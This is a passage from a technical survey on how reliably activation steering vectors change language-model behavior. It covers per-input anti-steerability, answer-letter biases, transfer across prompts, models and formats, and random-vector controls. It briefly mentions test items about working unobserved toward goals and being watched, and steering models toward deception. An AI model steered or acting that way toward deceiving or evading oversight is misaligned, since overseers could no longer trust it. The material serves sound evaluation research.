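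Which method performs better could depend on whether the methods are compared at equal fluency or equal accuracy, because measures of quality don't always move together. In Louapre's sweep, fluency and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.80, so some replies were fluent but didn't answer the request, and others answered it in awkward prose.

A ratio of gains is equally unreliable for measuring how well a vector transfers to a new kind of prompt or a new model. On Louapre's two prompts, testing at a strength of 8 would suggest that the vector works for questions about identity but doesn't transfer to business advice, and testing at 11 would suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell with relative strength in the Qwen3 models, and that it peaked at a different strength in each model. At any one strength, some models may therefore be short of their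 peak and others past it. Researchers have to measure the effect across a range of strengths in both settings to tell whether a vector has less effect in the new setting or just needs a different strength.

Correlations can also hide how a relationship changes with steering strength. In Louapre's sweep, mentions of the tower and repeated phrases both increased at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the mentions disappeared while the repetition got worse. These opposite trends canceled out, so the correlation between the two over the whole sweep was zero.

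Two methods with the same average coherence can fail in different ways. One might make every reply slightly awkward, while the other leaves most replies intact and turns the rest into gibberish. Removing unreadable replies before scoring can hide these failures, because a method that ruins nine out of ten replies could still score highly on the one that remains. Ye and colleagues kept unreadable replies in the score by counting a reply as a success only if it was readable and showed the target behavior.

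## Input-by-input measurements of steering reliability

A steering vector that works on average can still push many inputs away from the target. On the standard multiple-choice tests, about a third of inputs move the wrong way, and for the hardest behaviors about half do. Making the same change to the layer, strength or training prompts for every input hardly helps. Choosing layers separately for each input helps more, but finding the best layers requires knowing the target answer in advance.

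### How an average hides opposite effects

Suppose a researcher steers a model on five multiple-choice questions at three strengths. The table gives invented logit differences, which are positive when the target answer has the higher logit.

| Input | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
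| Average | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |

Steering at α = 1 raises the average logit difference from 0.8 to 1.8, but the model gives the target answer to four of the five questions with or without it. With steering, the model switches to the target answer on input 1 and away from it on input 5. Steering lowers the logit difference on inputs 4 and 5, so both count as anti-steerable, although the model still gives the target answer on input 4.

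The slope in the last column is the steerability of each input. Tan and colleagues fit it to seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Because these are spaced evenly around zero, the least-squares slope simplifies to

steerability = Σ α m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α m(α) / 7

where m(α) is the logit difference at strength α. The slope of the average curve is always the average of the individual slopes, so a study that reports only the average curve gives no information about their spread.

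### Forty behaviors, one input at a time

Tan and colleagues published the first large study of this spread in 2024. They used 40 datasets, mostly of questions that a language model had written to test other models' traits and opinions. A typical question quotes a statement, such as one about working unobserved to reach one's goals, and asks whether the model would say it. Each dataset had about 1,000 questions, half of them kept for testing. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

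For every behavior, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some of them. For the behaviors that were easiest to steer, such as willingness to accept a change to a neutral goal, most inputs had slopes clustered around a single, clearly positive value. For several of the hardest, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative. Some of these hard behaviors, including a preference for small immediate rewards, had two separate clusters of slopes, sometimes with one below zero.

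A vector unrelated to the behavior would move inputs up or down at random, giving a share near one half. That share alone therefore shows that the vector is useless for the behavior, not that it reliably causes the opposite. The two clusters are more informative because they suggest that the vector consistently affects something other than the behavior, and that this effect helps on some questions and hurts on others.

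The same behaviors tended to be hard to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' steerabilities was 0.77, and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The spread within each dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.47.

### Biases toward one answer

A steering vector can affect the answer's wording or position as well as the behavior. Tan and colleagues split the test questions by whether the target answer was A or B and, where it applied, by whether it was Yes or No. Average steerability differed greatly between these groups. Models were generally easier to steer toward Yes than toward No. They showed no general preference between A and B, but strong preferences appeared in individual datasets. For example, willingness to accept a neutral goal was easier to steer when the target answer was B.

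They call this steerability bias. Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 0.5 to the logit difference through the vector's effect on the behavior, and also adds 2 to the logit of Yes relative to No. The slope is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 on questions where the target answer is Yes, and 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 where it is No. If there are equal numbers of each kind of question, average steerability is 0.5 and half the inputs are anti-steerable.

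Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that each answer was the target equally often, but the bias remained. They don't establish why, but there are at least two possible explanations. The contributions of Yes and No may not be equal and opposite. For example, if the average difference is (1,3) for questions where Yes is the target and (1,−2) where No is, and the second number measures the push toward "Yes", their average is (1,0.5), which still pushes toward "Yes". Alternatively, the vector may not favor either answer, but the later layers may respond to it differently depending on which answer is the target.

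Calibrating the model's answers doesn't help either. Subtracting a constant from B's logit can correct a model's bias toward B, but it shifts the whole curve up or down and leaves its slope unchanged.

In some datasets, the two biases accounted for a large part of the variation between inputs. In others, most of it remained unexplained, so removing every trace of A, B, Yes and No would not make all behaviors reliable. (Tests with changed answer labels, covered in the next section, examine this further.)

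### Changed prompts

A vector built on one kind of prompt often has to work on another. Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message or replaced the system prompt, for example with "You believe you are being watched by humans." They then scaled the vectors to the same length and applied those built under one prompt to questions asked under another. In the hardest condition, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and applied it to questions where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

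Behaviors that were easier to steer than others with the original prompt tended to remain so after the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A rank correlation measures only how similar the order is, so it would be 1 even if every slope had fallen by half. Average steerability did fall, particularly in Qwen.

They measured the loss as relative steerability, which is the slope of the transferred vector divided by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt. For example, slopes of 1.2 and 2 give a relative steerability of 0.6. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, although the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

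A logit difference can't show whether steering under a new prompt damages the text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on free-form text in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared how well 23 methods, including written prompts and fine-tuning, bring a given concept into answers. For each method, they chose one strength on English prompts and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The table compares three of the methods in Gemma 2 2B with the unsteered model in the same language.

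| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance lost, English / other | Fluency lost, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference-of-means vectors introduced the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but did more than twice as much damage. Of the 13 methods with a useful effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. If the test had counted only mentions of the concept, nearly all of the difference-of-means effect would have appeared to transfer.

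These figures may understate how well a difference-of-means vector can steer. Yang and colleagues added the vector at layer 20 to use the same layer as the other methods, but Tan and colleagues found that layer 14 worked best for the same model on multiple-choice questions.

### Seven kinds of training prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better-written training examples would fix unreliable steering. They used 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, again at layer 13. They varied whether the training prompts included an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples of it. At least one of these had to be present for the positive and negative versions to differ, which left seven combinations. They read the vector at the answer if there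 was one and at the last prompt token otherwise. They built each vector from 250 training pairs and tested all of them on the same kind of plain question.

All seven prompt types moved the average logit difference toward the target, and none was clearly best. Overall, about a third of the inputs moved away from the target, with the share ranging from 29% to 43% between prompt types and from 3% to 50% between datasets. Braun and colleagues count an input as anti-steerable if its logit difference falls between α = 0 and α = 1, while Tan and colleagues use the slope over all seven strengths. The two methods can disagree when the logit difference doesn't change linearly with α. For example, an input with logit differences of −3, 2 and 1 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1 has a positive slope, but its logit difference falls from 2 to 1 between α = 0 and α = 1.

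The vectors differed much more than their average results did. For the same behavior, cosine similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 (nearly orthogonal) to 0.86. One reason is that the model computes something different when it is about to choose an answer than when the answer is already written.

Braun, whose thesis extends this work, also checked whether the seven vectors succeed on the same inputs. Their average effects correlated strongly across datasets, above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types, but their effects on individual inputs correlated much less. At that level, vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so they tended to work better on inputs where those worked worse. An input can therefore be anti-steerable for one vector and steerable for another. Combining several vectors might help if their errors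 partly cancel, but Braun doesn't test this.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work. The first is how closely the individual differences agree in direction with the steering vector. For each training pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between its difference Δᵢ and the average difference s, then took the mean:

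agreement = mean of (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

Agreement is closely related to the cancellation described in the section on normalization. If all the differences have the same length, agreement is the length of their average, s, divided by that length. For example, agreement is 0.5 when s is half as long as each difference. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

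The second property is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector, measured by d′, which Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers. The two groups formed tight, separate clusters for easily steered behaviors but overlapped for the others. Researchers can compute both measures before any steering and use them to spot behaviors that are unlikely to steer well.

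In the thesis, Braun also projected the activations onto directions chosen by two kinds of trained classifier. Higher d′ along these directions again went with better steering, but the two groups of activations hardly overlapped even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This separation may only reflect overfitting, because the classifiers had 4,096 weights and Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations used to train them. A linear classifier with that many weights can separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random. Only activations kept out of training could show whether the model clearly distinguishes the two kinds of answer in a way that the difference of means misses.

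Agreement between the differences also predicts reliability less well when the training prompts change. Adding an instruction raised agreement considerably but didn't make steering more reliable, probably because the same instruction appears in every pair and adds the same difference each time. This would raise agreement whether or not the differences capture how the model would answer the test questions. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviors with the same kind of prompt, but raising it won't necessarily improve the vector.

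### The limits of a fixed vector

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behavior well. Suppose half the inputs need a change of (2,1) to show the behavior and the other half need (−2,1). The average is (0,1), which has the second component that both halves need but lacks the first. Raising the steering strength α only lengthens (0,1), so it can't supply the missing component. A method that chose a direction for each input could help both halves.

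This explanation fits the low agreement in the hard datasets, but so do others. Tan and colleagues point out that a dataset may be of poor quality, or that the model may represent what researchers call one behavior as several. In the second case, the differences would point in different directions even if each of those behaviors had its own consistent direction. To separate these explanations, researchers could split a dataset into groups with similar differences and build a vector for each. If steering became reliable within groups, the problem would be the definition of the behavior; otherwise, a method that adjusts to each input would be more promising.

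### The training sample

Another possible cause of poor steering is an unlucky choice of training examples. If the differences scatter randomly around the true average, the cosine similarity between a vector built from n pairs and the true one is roughly

1 / √(1 + (1/c² − 1)/n)

where c is the agreement defined above. For an easy behavior with c = 0.5, 15 pairs give a similarity of 0.91 and 150 pairs give 0.99. For a hard one with c = 0.25, the figures are 0.71 and 0.95. Hard behaviors need more examples, but the benefit soon runs out. At 250 pairs, the estimate for the hard behavior is already 0.97.

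Braun's measurements are consistent with this estimate. Braun built vectors from 25 random samples of each size and compared them with a vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the average similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and the vectors for easily steered behaviors stabilized with fewer pairs. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises the similarity slightly. Vectors built with an instruction and no appended answer reached 0.95 with only 10 pairs for most datasets, but they steered no more reliably than the others, so a stable vector doesn't guarantee reliable steering.

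The choice of training examples matters much more when there are few of them. Braun and colleagues report that with 5 to 30 training examples, steering vectors from the same prompt type varied so much that the variation hid the differences between prompt types. If a study draws only one sample of this size per method, a method can easily appear better because of a lucky sample.

Yang and colleagues propose two measures of this dependence. Sample efficiency is the share of a method's full-data gain that remains when the method is given fewer examples. Sample sensitivity is how much the gain varies between training sets of the same size. If three sets of 20 examples give gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, but a researcher with only one set could have reported any of the three.

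In Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors kept a relatively large share of their effect with a few examples, while several trained methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, needed more. A method can keep a large share of its effect and still be weak. For example, a method that falls from 0.20 to 0.16 keeps 80% of its effect, while one that falls from 1.0 to 0.5 keeps 50% but is still about three times as strong. Yang and colleagues kept each method's steering strength fixed while they varied the number of examples. Vectors from smaller samples may need a different strength, so some of the loss could come from tuning.

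### What retuning can fix

If the slope is positive, a higher strength can eventually produce the target answer, provided the line stays straight and the text stays readable. The strength needed is the starting deficit divided by the slope. An input that starts at −6 with a slope of 3 needs α = 2. With a slope of 1.5, it needs α = 4, which won't work if the text becomes unreadable at α = 3. If the slope is negative, every increase in strength makes the result worse. Reversing the vector would help that input but harm the inputs with positive slopes, so the researcher would have to know which inputs to reverse it for.

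Tan and colleagues checked whether poor settings could explain their weakest results. They repeated the layer sweep on the datasets that steered worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. They also recalculated steerability over other ranges of steering strength and found much the same pattern. These checks, together with the results for prompt types and sample size, make it unlikely that any single new setting for a whole dataset would solve the problem in these models.

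Those checks still assume that every input should get the same layer and strength. A layer that is best on average might be wrong for many individual inputs, and a sweep over average steerability wouldn't reveal this.

### Choosing layers for each input

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) chose up to five layers separately for each input, whereas *Where to Steer*, mentioned earlier, chooses only one. They tested six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies, in Llama 3 8B Instruct and Aya Expanse 8B. Each question asks for a Yes or No, and they measured how much steering raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait.

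Researchers can find the best layers for an input by steering the model at each layer in turn and measuring how much the probability of the target answer rises. This requires knowing whether the target answer is Yes or No, which a test set specifies but a new user's question doesn't. The same problem affects any search that selects, for each input, the setting that moves the model furthest toward the target.

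Their method replaces the missing answer with predictions:

1. On training questions with known answers, steer at each of the 32 layers separately and record the gains.
2. Train a small network to predict these gains from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the meaning of the prompt.
3. Train a classifier on the same embedding to predict whether the target answer is Yes or No.
4. For a new prompt, rank the layers by predicted gain and add them to the steering one at a time.
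5. After each addition, check the probability of the predicted answer. Stop when it no longer rises or when the model starts to favor words other than Yes and No, and keep the best result so far.

The table compares ways of choosing three layers, without the stopping rule in the last step. It covers only inputs where the unsteered model gave the target answer a probability below 99%, since the others have almost no room to improve. The figures are gains in percentage points, averaged over the six traits.

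| How the three layers were chosen | Needs the test answers | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all inputs, by LayerNavigator | no | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Same for all inputs, best average effect on the test inputs | yes | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Predicted for each input | no | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best three single layers for each input | yes | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Best of all 4,960 sets for each input | yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |

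For each trait, Nelwan and Wicaksono divide the gain from the layers their method predicts by the gain from the best set of layers. This ratio averages 93% in Llama and 65% in Aya. Taking the three layers with the largest individual effects does nearly as well as searching every set, probably because neighboring layers have similar vectors and are often interchangeable.

The benefit of choosing layers separately for each input depends on the baseline. LayerNavigator is a weak baseline here, particularly in Aya, because it chooses layers from the activations without testing their effect. The per-input method is trained on questions with known answers, which a researcher could also use to find the best fixed set of layers. The second row approximates this fixed set, but slightly overstates its performance because it uses the test questions. Predicted layers gained 6 points over the second row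 in Llama and almost nothing in Aya, and most of the differences for individual traits were not significant.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also report that, for every trait and model, an input's own best layers worked better than those chosen for a comparable input. They take this as evidence that the best layers depend on the input. But if the search tried every set of layers, no other set could do better on that input, so only the size of the gap would be informative.

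### What the choice of layers corrects

Part of the gain may come from avoiding the Yes and No biases that Tan and colleagues found. In Llama, the best fixed set of layers raised the target probability by about 10 to 19 points when the target answer was Yes and lowered it when the target answer was No. Across both models, the best fixed set of five layers turned 249 right answers wrong and 228 wrong answers right. A method that chooses layers for each input can use layers that favor Yes on one question and layers that favor No on another. Nelwan and Wicaksono acknowledge that their vectors still lean toward particular answer words. The gain might be smaller for free text, which usually has no single answer word, but they didn't test this.

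Another part comes from steering less. In a third of its choices in Llama and 61% in Aya, the search over all sets included one of the three lowest layers, where steering does almost nothing. The choice of layers therefore also affects the total steering strength, even though the strength at each layer is fixed.

The classifier in the third step predicts the target answer correctly about 97% of the time. When steered at three predicted layers, Llama gave that answer an average probability of about 94%, and Aya about 90%. Printing the classifier's prediction would therefore work at least as well as steering for these questions. The method is useful only if the layers it chooses also improve replies for which no such answer can be predicted.

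### Choosing a strength for each input

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) vary the steering strength instead. They measure the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector representing the prompt's concept, and use it to set the mean and spread of a normal distribution. They draw several strengths from this distribution and compare the resulting logit differences. They widen the distribution when the similarity is low, because they found that such prompts often moved the wrong way.

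They report a better logit difference on more than 77% of prompts, so fewer than 23% didn't improve even with a strength chosen for each prompt. The figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because the paper defines the logit difference as the original output's logits minus the steered output's, not as one answer's logit minus the other's. If the method in practice compares the two answers, choosing the best strength again requires knowing which answer is the target.

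### Inputs that no choice of layers moved

On some inputs, none of the methods that Nelwan and Wicaksono tried changed the model's answer. Of 206 test inputs on which the model initially strongly disfavored the target answer, 155 produced the same answer whichever layers were steered. The best single method changed the answer on about a quarter of the 206, even with access to the correct answers.

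They describe these inputs as a limit of steering with a fixed strength. They tested only two rules for setting the strength, a multiplier of 1 at every layer and a smaller one that shrinks as the number of layers grows, so some of the 155 might still change at a higher strength. Raising the strength could also garble the text. With a multiplier of 1, the number of badly garbled explanations for one trait in Llama rose from 30 with three layers to 624 with five. The other traits showed little of this damage, so how far the strength can be raised probably differs by trait. To find out how many of the 155 cannot be changed by steering, researchers would have to raise the strength on each one until either the answer changes or the text breaks down.

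## Repeat tests on other models, behaviors and answer formats

Settings that work in one model often fail in another, although searching for new settings recovers part of the lost performance. Changing the answer format can reduce performance more. When researchers reversed the answer letters on one multiple-choice test, the average effect of their steering vectors fell to zero, because the vectors had partly been making particular letters more likely. Comparisons with random vectors don't reveal this problem.

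### Other models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested three methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each tested only a few. None of the methods steers with a difference of means, but all three depend on a choice of layer.

The first method, DoLa, adjusts next-word probabilities instead of adding a vector. It converts the activation at an earlier layer into next-word probabilities, as the logit lens does, and favors words whose probability grows by the largest factor between that layer and the last. For example, it favors a word that rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, over one that doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The researcher specifies a set of candidate layers, and for each new word DoLa uses the one whose predictions differ most from the last layer's.

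The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models, trying four sets of candidate layers in each. With the best settings they tried for each model, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. In the other eight models it stayed the same or fell, by as much as 5 points in Qwen2 72B. Pythia got worse on a second test, which asks for the correct continuation of a news story, so only Llama 7B improved on both tests.

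DoLa relies on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. Da Silva and colleagues found instead that true and false answers start to become likely at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer does little to distinguish them. But they describe the same pattern in Llama 7B and Pythia, where DoLa did help on TruthfulQA, so the pattern can't fully explain why DoLa doesn't help elsewhere.

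The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector for a task such as giving antonyms, researchers run the model on prompts with ten examples and average each attention head's output across those prompts. They sum these averages over the heads that matter most for the task and add the resulting function vector at one layer of a prompt without examples. The simpler task vector is the whole activation at one layer of a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer of a prompt without any.

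Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation, and searched every layer. For function vectors, they ran one search with settings close to the original and another over eight head counts and eight strengths. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five examples.

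| Accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The default settings explain only some of the failures. In a 32-layer model, the full search tries 2,048 combinations of layer, heads and strength and keeps the best score on only 50 test words, which should favor the method. The method still recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

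The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models no layer worked. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but badly on average across layers, so a researcher who copied a layer number from another model could easily have missed the effect. The number of heads needed also varied. In GPT-J, an older model used in the original work, ten heads were generally enough. For capital cities in Mistral 7B v0.3, function vectors had no effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural difference that would predict which models respond and found none.

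Layers for CAA seem to carry over better, at least between similar models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied CAA to seven behaviors in four models and chose a layer for each behavior on validation questions. The three models with 32 layers all did best between layers 11 and 16. Layer 13, which Panickssery and colleagues had chosen for Llama 2 7B Chat, was the best layer in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behavior. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the best layers were 17 to 19, so a researcher who reused either layer 13 or its relative depth of 0.42 would have missed them.

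### Other behaviors

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) kept the model and layer fixed and varied the behavior. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 targets: personality traits, misaligned behavior such as deception, stock characters such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style choices such as double spacing. They tried strengths from 1 to 20, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the target behavior, coherence and relevance.

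As steering strength increased, the score for the target typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Stock characters and matters of style had the highest peak scores. Scores for personality traits and misaligned behavior peaked lower and began to fall at lower strengths, and public figures did worst. A few targets, mostly matters of style, benefited from stronger steering.

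The ranking of the types is less certain than the shape of the curves. In a separate comparison with written prompts, steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits, 67.1 for stock characters and 51.4 for public figures. Bas and Novak don't explain why personality traits do so much better here than in the strength curves. They conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. But the same model scored 89.1 on public figures when a prompt told it whom to play, so it had the knowledge, and the vector at layer 15 failed to elicit it. A vector at another layer might have done better.

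They also tested whether a behavior is easier to steer when its positive and negative examples are further apart. Across the 50 behaviors, the correlation between this separation and the average score was −0.045. With so few behaviors, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible. It is also unclear what they measured, because they describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.

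This result is compatible with using d′ to choose a layer, which only requires comparing layers for the same behavior. Suppose one behavior has separations of 2, 4 and 3 at three layers, and steering there gains 10, 30 and 20 points. A second behavior has separations of 6, 8 and 7 and gains of 5, 15 and 10. In both cases, steering works best at the layer with the largest separation, but at that layer the second behavior has twice the separation of the first and half the gain. Much of what makes a behavior hard to steer, such as how often the unsteered model already shows it, is the same at every layer and so doesn't affect which layer is best.

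It is harder to reconcile with the results of Braun and colleagues, who did compare behaviors and found that those with a higher d′ were easier to steer. One possible reason is that d′, unlike raw separation, accounts for scatter. Two groups 10 apart with a scatter of 10 overlap heavily, while two groups 4 apart with a scatter of 1 hardly overlap, even though the first pair has the larger raw separation. A larger raw separation also produces a longer steering vector. Unless the researcher rescales the vector, its effect peaks at a lower coefficient, which could lower its average effect over a range of coefficients.

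The same point applies to Bas and Novak's advice about training data. For a vegan persona, both the best coefficient and the coefficient at which the text broke down were higher for vectors built from more examples. Bas and Novak attribute this to less noise in the vector. But they also report that the raw difference shrank as they added examples, so a given coefficient may have steered the model less strongly.

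### Other answer formats

Researchers often build and test a vector on questions with the same answer format. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, changed the format after building the vector. They are not the team that compared breaking points for different tokens. Their main dataset, NormBank, asks whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

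In the questions used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore push the model toward the idea of "expected", the letter C, or both. Gao and colleagues read each vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and added it at the same token, about three quarters of the way through the layers of four models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B). They then tested the unchanged vectors on new questions.

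| Format | Answers for taboo, normal, expected | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | A, B, C | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters | C, B, A | 0.00 |
| Direct | the words themselves | 5.49 |
| Opaque | dax, blicket, wug | 4.71 |

The standardized effect is the average difference between the steering vector's effect and that of a random vector of the same length, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across test pairs. For example, an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives 5. This measures how consistently the steering vector has a larger effect than a random one within a format, not how far answers move, so 5.49 doesn't mean that the vectors worked better with words than with the original letters.

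A vector's effects through meaning and through letter can cancel out when the letters are reversed. For example, if a vector adds 1 to the target's score through its meaning and 1 through its letter, the total is 2 with the original letters, 0 with reversed letters and 1 with no letters. In the actual results with reversed letters, the scores moved toward the right meaning in 6 to 8 of the 12 combinations of model and vector, depending on the random vectors used for comparison, and away from it in the rest. The scores still moved toward the old letters, by an average of 3.19 in log probability, compared with 4.63 in the original format.

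The strong results for words and invented words suggest that the vectors carry some meaning. On the letter questions, though, the vectors usually followed the letter more than the meaning. Gao and colleagues tried all five ways of reassigning A, B and C, and in each one the average push toward the old letter was larger than the push toward the intended label. They then changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The vectors still favored the label in the same place in its sequence, but much less strongly. For example, a vector that had favored C also favored Z and 3. Qwen was an exception, as its vectors followed the meaning more than the letter across all these variations.

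With all vectors scaled to the same length, those from halfway up the models pushed slightly more toward the meaning than toward the letters, while those from depths of 0.75 and 0.875 clearly pushed more toward the letters. Reading the vector at the end of the scenario, before the model has seen the options, removed 98% of the push toward the old letters. It also removed more than half of the already small push toward the meaning, which left a weak vector rather than a better one.

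Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small part of each vector. They found the few directions in which a slight change most affects the choice between A, B and C. The part along those directions made up 15% of the vector's squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect. The rest produced about 1%.

Results on other datasets were mixed. When the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors again favored the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen. When the models judged actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors favored the meaning on average under every reassignment. In that test, Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at layers near the middle, where the vectors had also favored letters less on NormBank. The difference may therefore come from the layer as much as from the task.

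CAA vectors come from the answer letter itself, where the activation has to represent which letter it is. They should therefore be at least as exposed to this problem if one letter always goes with the behavior. Balancing the letters largely solves it. For hallucination and refusal in Llama 2, the published CAA vectors had 0.94 to 1.10 times their original effect after Gao and colleagues swapped A and B. On NormBank, averaging vectors built under all six assignments of the letters reduced letter-following in every model, and in three of the four the meaning then had the larger effect. The averaged vectors had only about a quarter of the original effect on the original format, but a larger effect than before when the answers were words. Much of the apparent strength of the first vectors had come from the letters. (Balancing doesn't remove every bias toward an answer word, as Tan and colleagues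 found.)

### What random and shuffled vectors can rule out

Raj's study has the most thorough set of controls. For each behavior and direction of steering, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on validation questions while limiting the loss in accuracy on three general benchmarks to 1, 3 or 5 points. This gave 109 settings. Steering moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on new questions, compared with 0.125 in validation.

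At each setting, Raj also tested 20 vectors of each of three kinds:

- **Norm-matched:** a random direction, scaled to the length of the steering vector.
- **Label-shuffled:** a vector built from the same examples after swapping the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs or so, then scaled to the same length.
- **Disruption-matched:** a random direction at whatever strength changes the model's next-word predictions on 48 unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does, to within 10%.

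All three had average effects close to zero in every model, between −0.011 and 0.014. This is only weak evidence that the individual effects were small. A random vector is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, and swapping all the labels reverses a shuffled vector. If opposite vectors have roughly opposite effects, the average will be near zero however large the individual effects are. The averages do show that disturbing the model doesn't by itself favor the target answer.

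A more informative measure is how often the steering vector beat nearly all of its 20 controls. Based on Raj's figures for each model, its effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for norm-matched vectors at 96% of the settings, for disruption-matched vectors at 84% and for shuffled vectors at 72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure for shuffled vectors was only 53%.

Shuffled vectors are probably harder to beat because they come from real activations. For example, if two pairs have differences (4,3) and (4,−3), their average is (4,0). Swapping the labels in the second pair turns its difference into (−4,3), so the average becomes (0,3), or (0,4) when scaled to the original length. The shuffled vector has lost the component the pairs share, but it still points in a direction in which the examples vary, and the model may respond strongly to changes in that direction.

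Most random directions hardly affect the output. Gao and colleagues compared random vectors confined to the few directions that control the answer letters with random vectors outside them. The confined vectors were less than half as long but changed the answer probabilities over 50 times as much. A norm-matched random vector can therefore have less effect than the tested vector simply because the output is insensitive to its direction, which is the reason to match disruption as well.

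A vector that favors the letter C could pass all three of these tests. It has a stronger effect than a random vector of equal length or equal disruption, and shuffling the labels destroys its link to the letter as well as to the behavior. The NormBank vectors beat norm-matched random vectors by a wide margin in the original format, and the problem appeared only when the answers were changed.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction, at six strengths, while OLMo 3.1 32B wrote open-ended stories. At the two highest strengths, adding it raised the share of events that changed relations, and subtracting it lowered the share. If steering only disrupted the model's writing in general, adding and subtracting would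 be unlikely to have opposite effects. However, Jung and colleagues counted a story with no events as having a share of zero, so broken text could explain part of the fall, though not the rise.

Their second control was a random vector of the same length, at right angles to the first. One such vector is too few, because it may happen to affect relations between characters or happen to do nothing, and only a larger set would show which result is typical. The finding also didn't carry over to a second model, Gemma 4 31B. In a pilot with that model, steering didn't control the events in both directions, although the probes predicted upcoming events better than they did in OLMo.

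| Control | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | any vector this long has the effect | the steering vector may only disturb the output more |
| Random vector of equal disruption | any equal disturbance has the effect | a push toward a letter or answer word |
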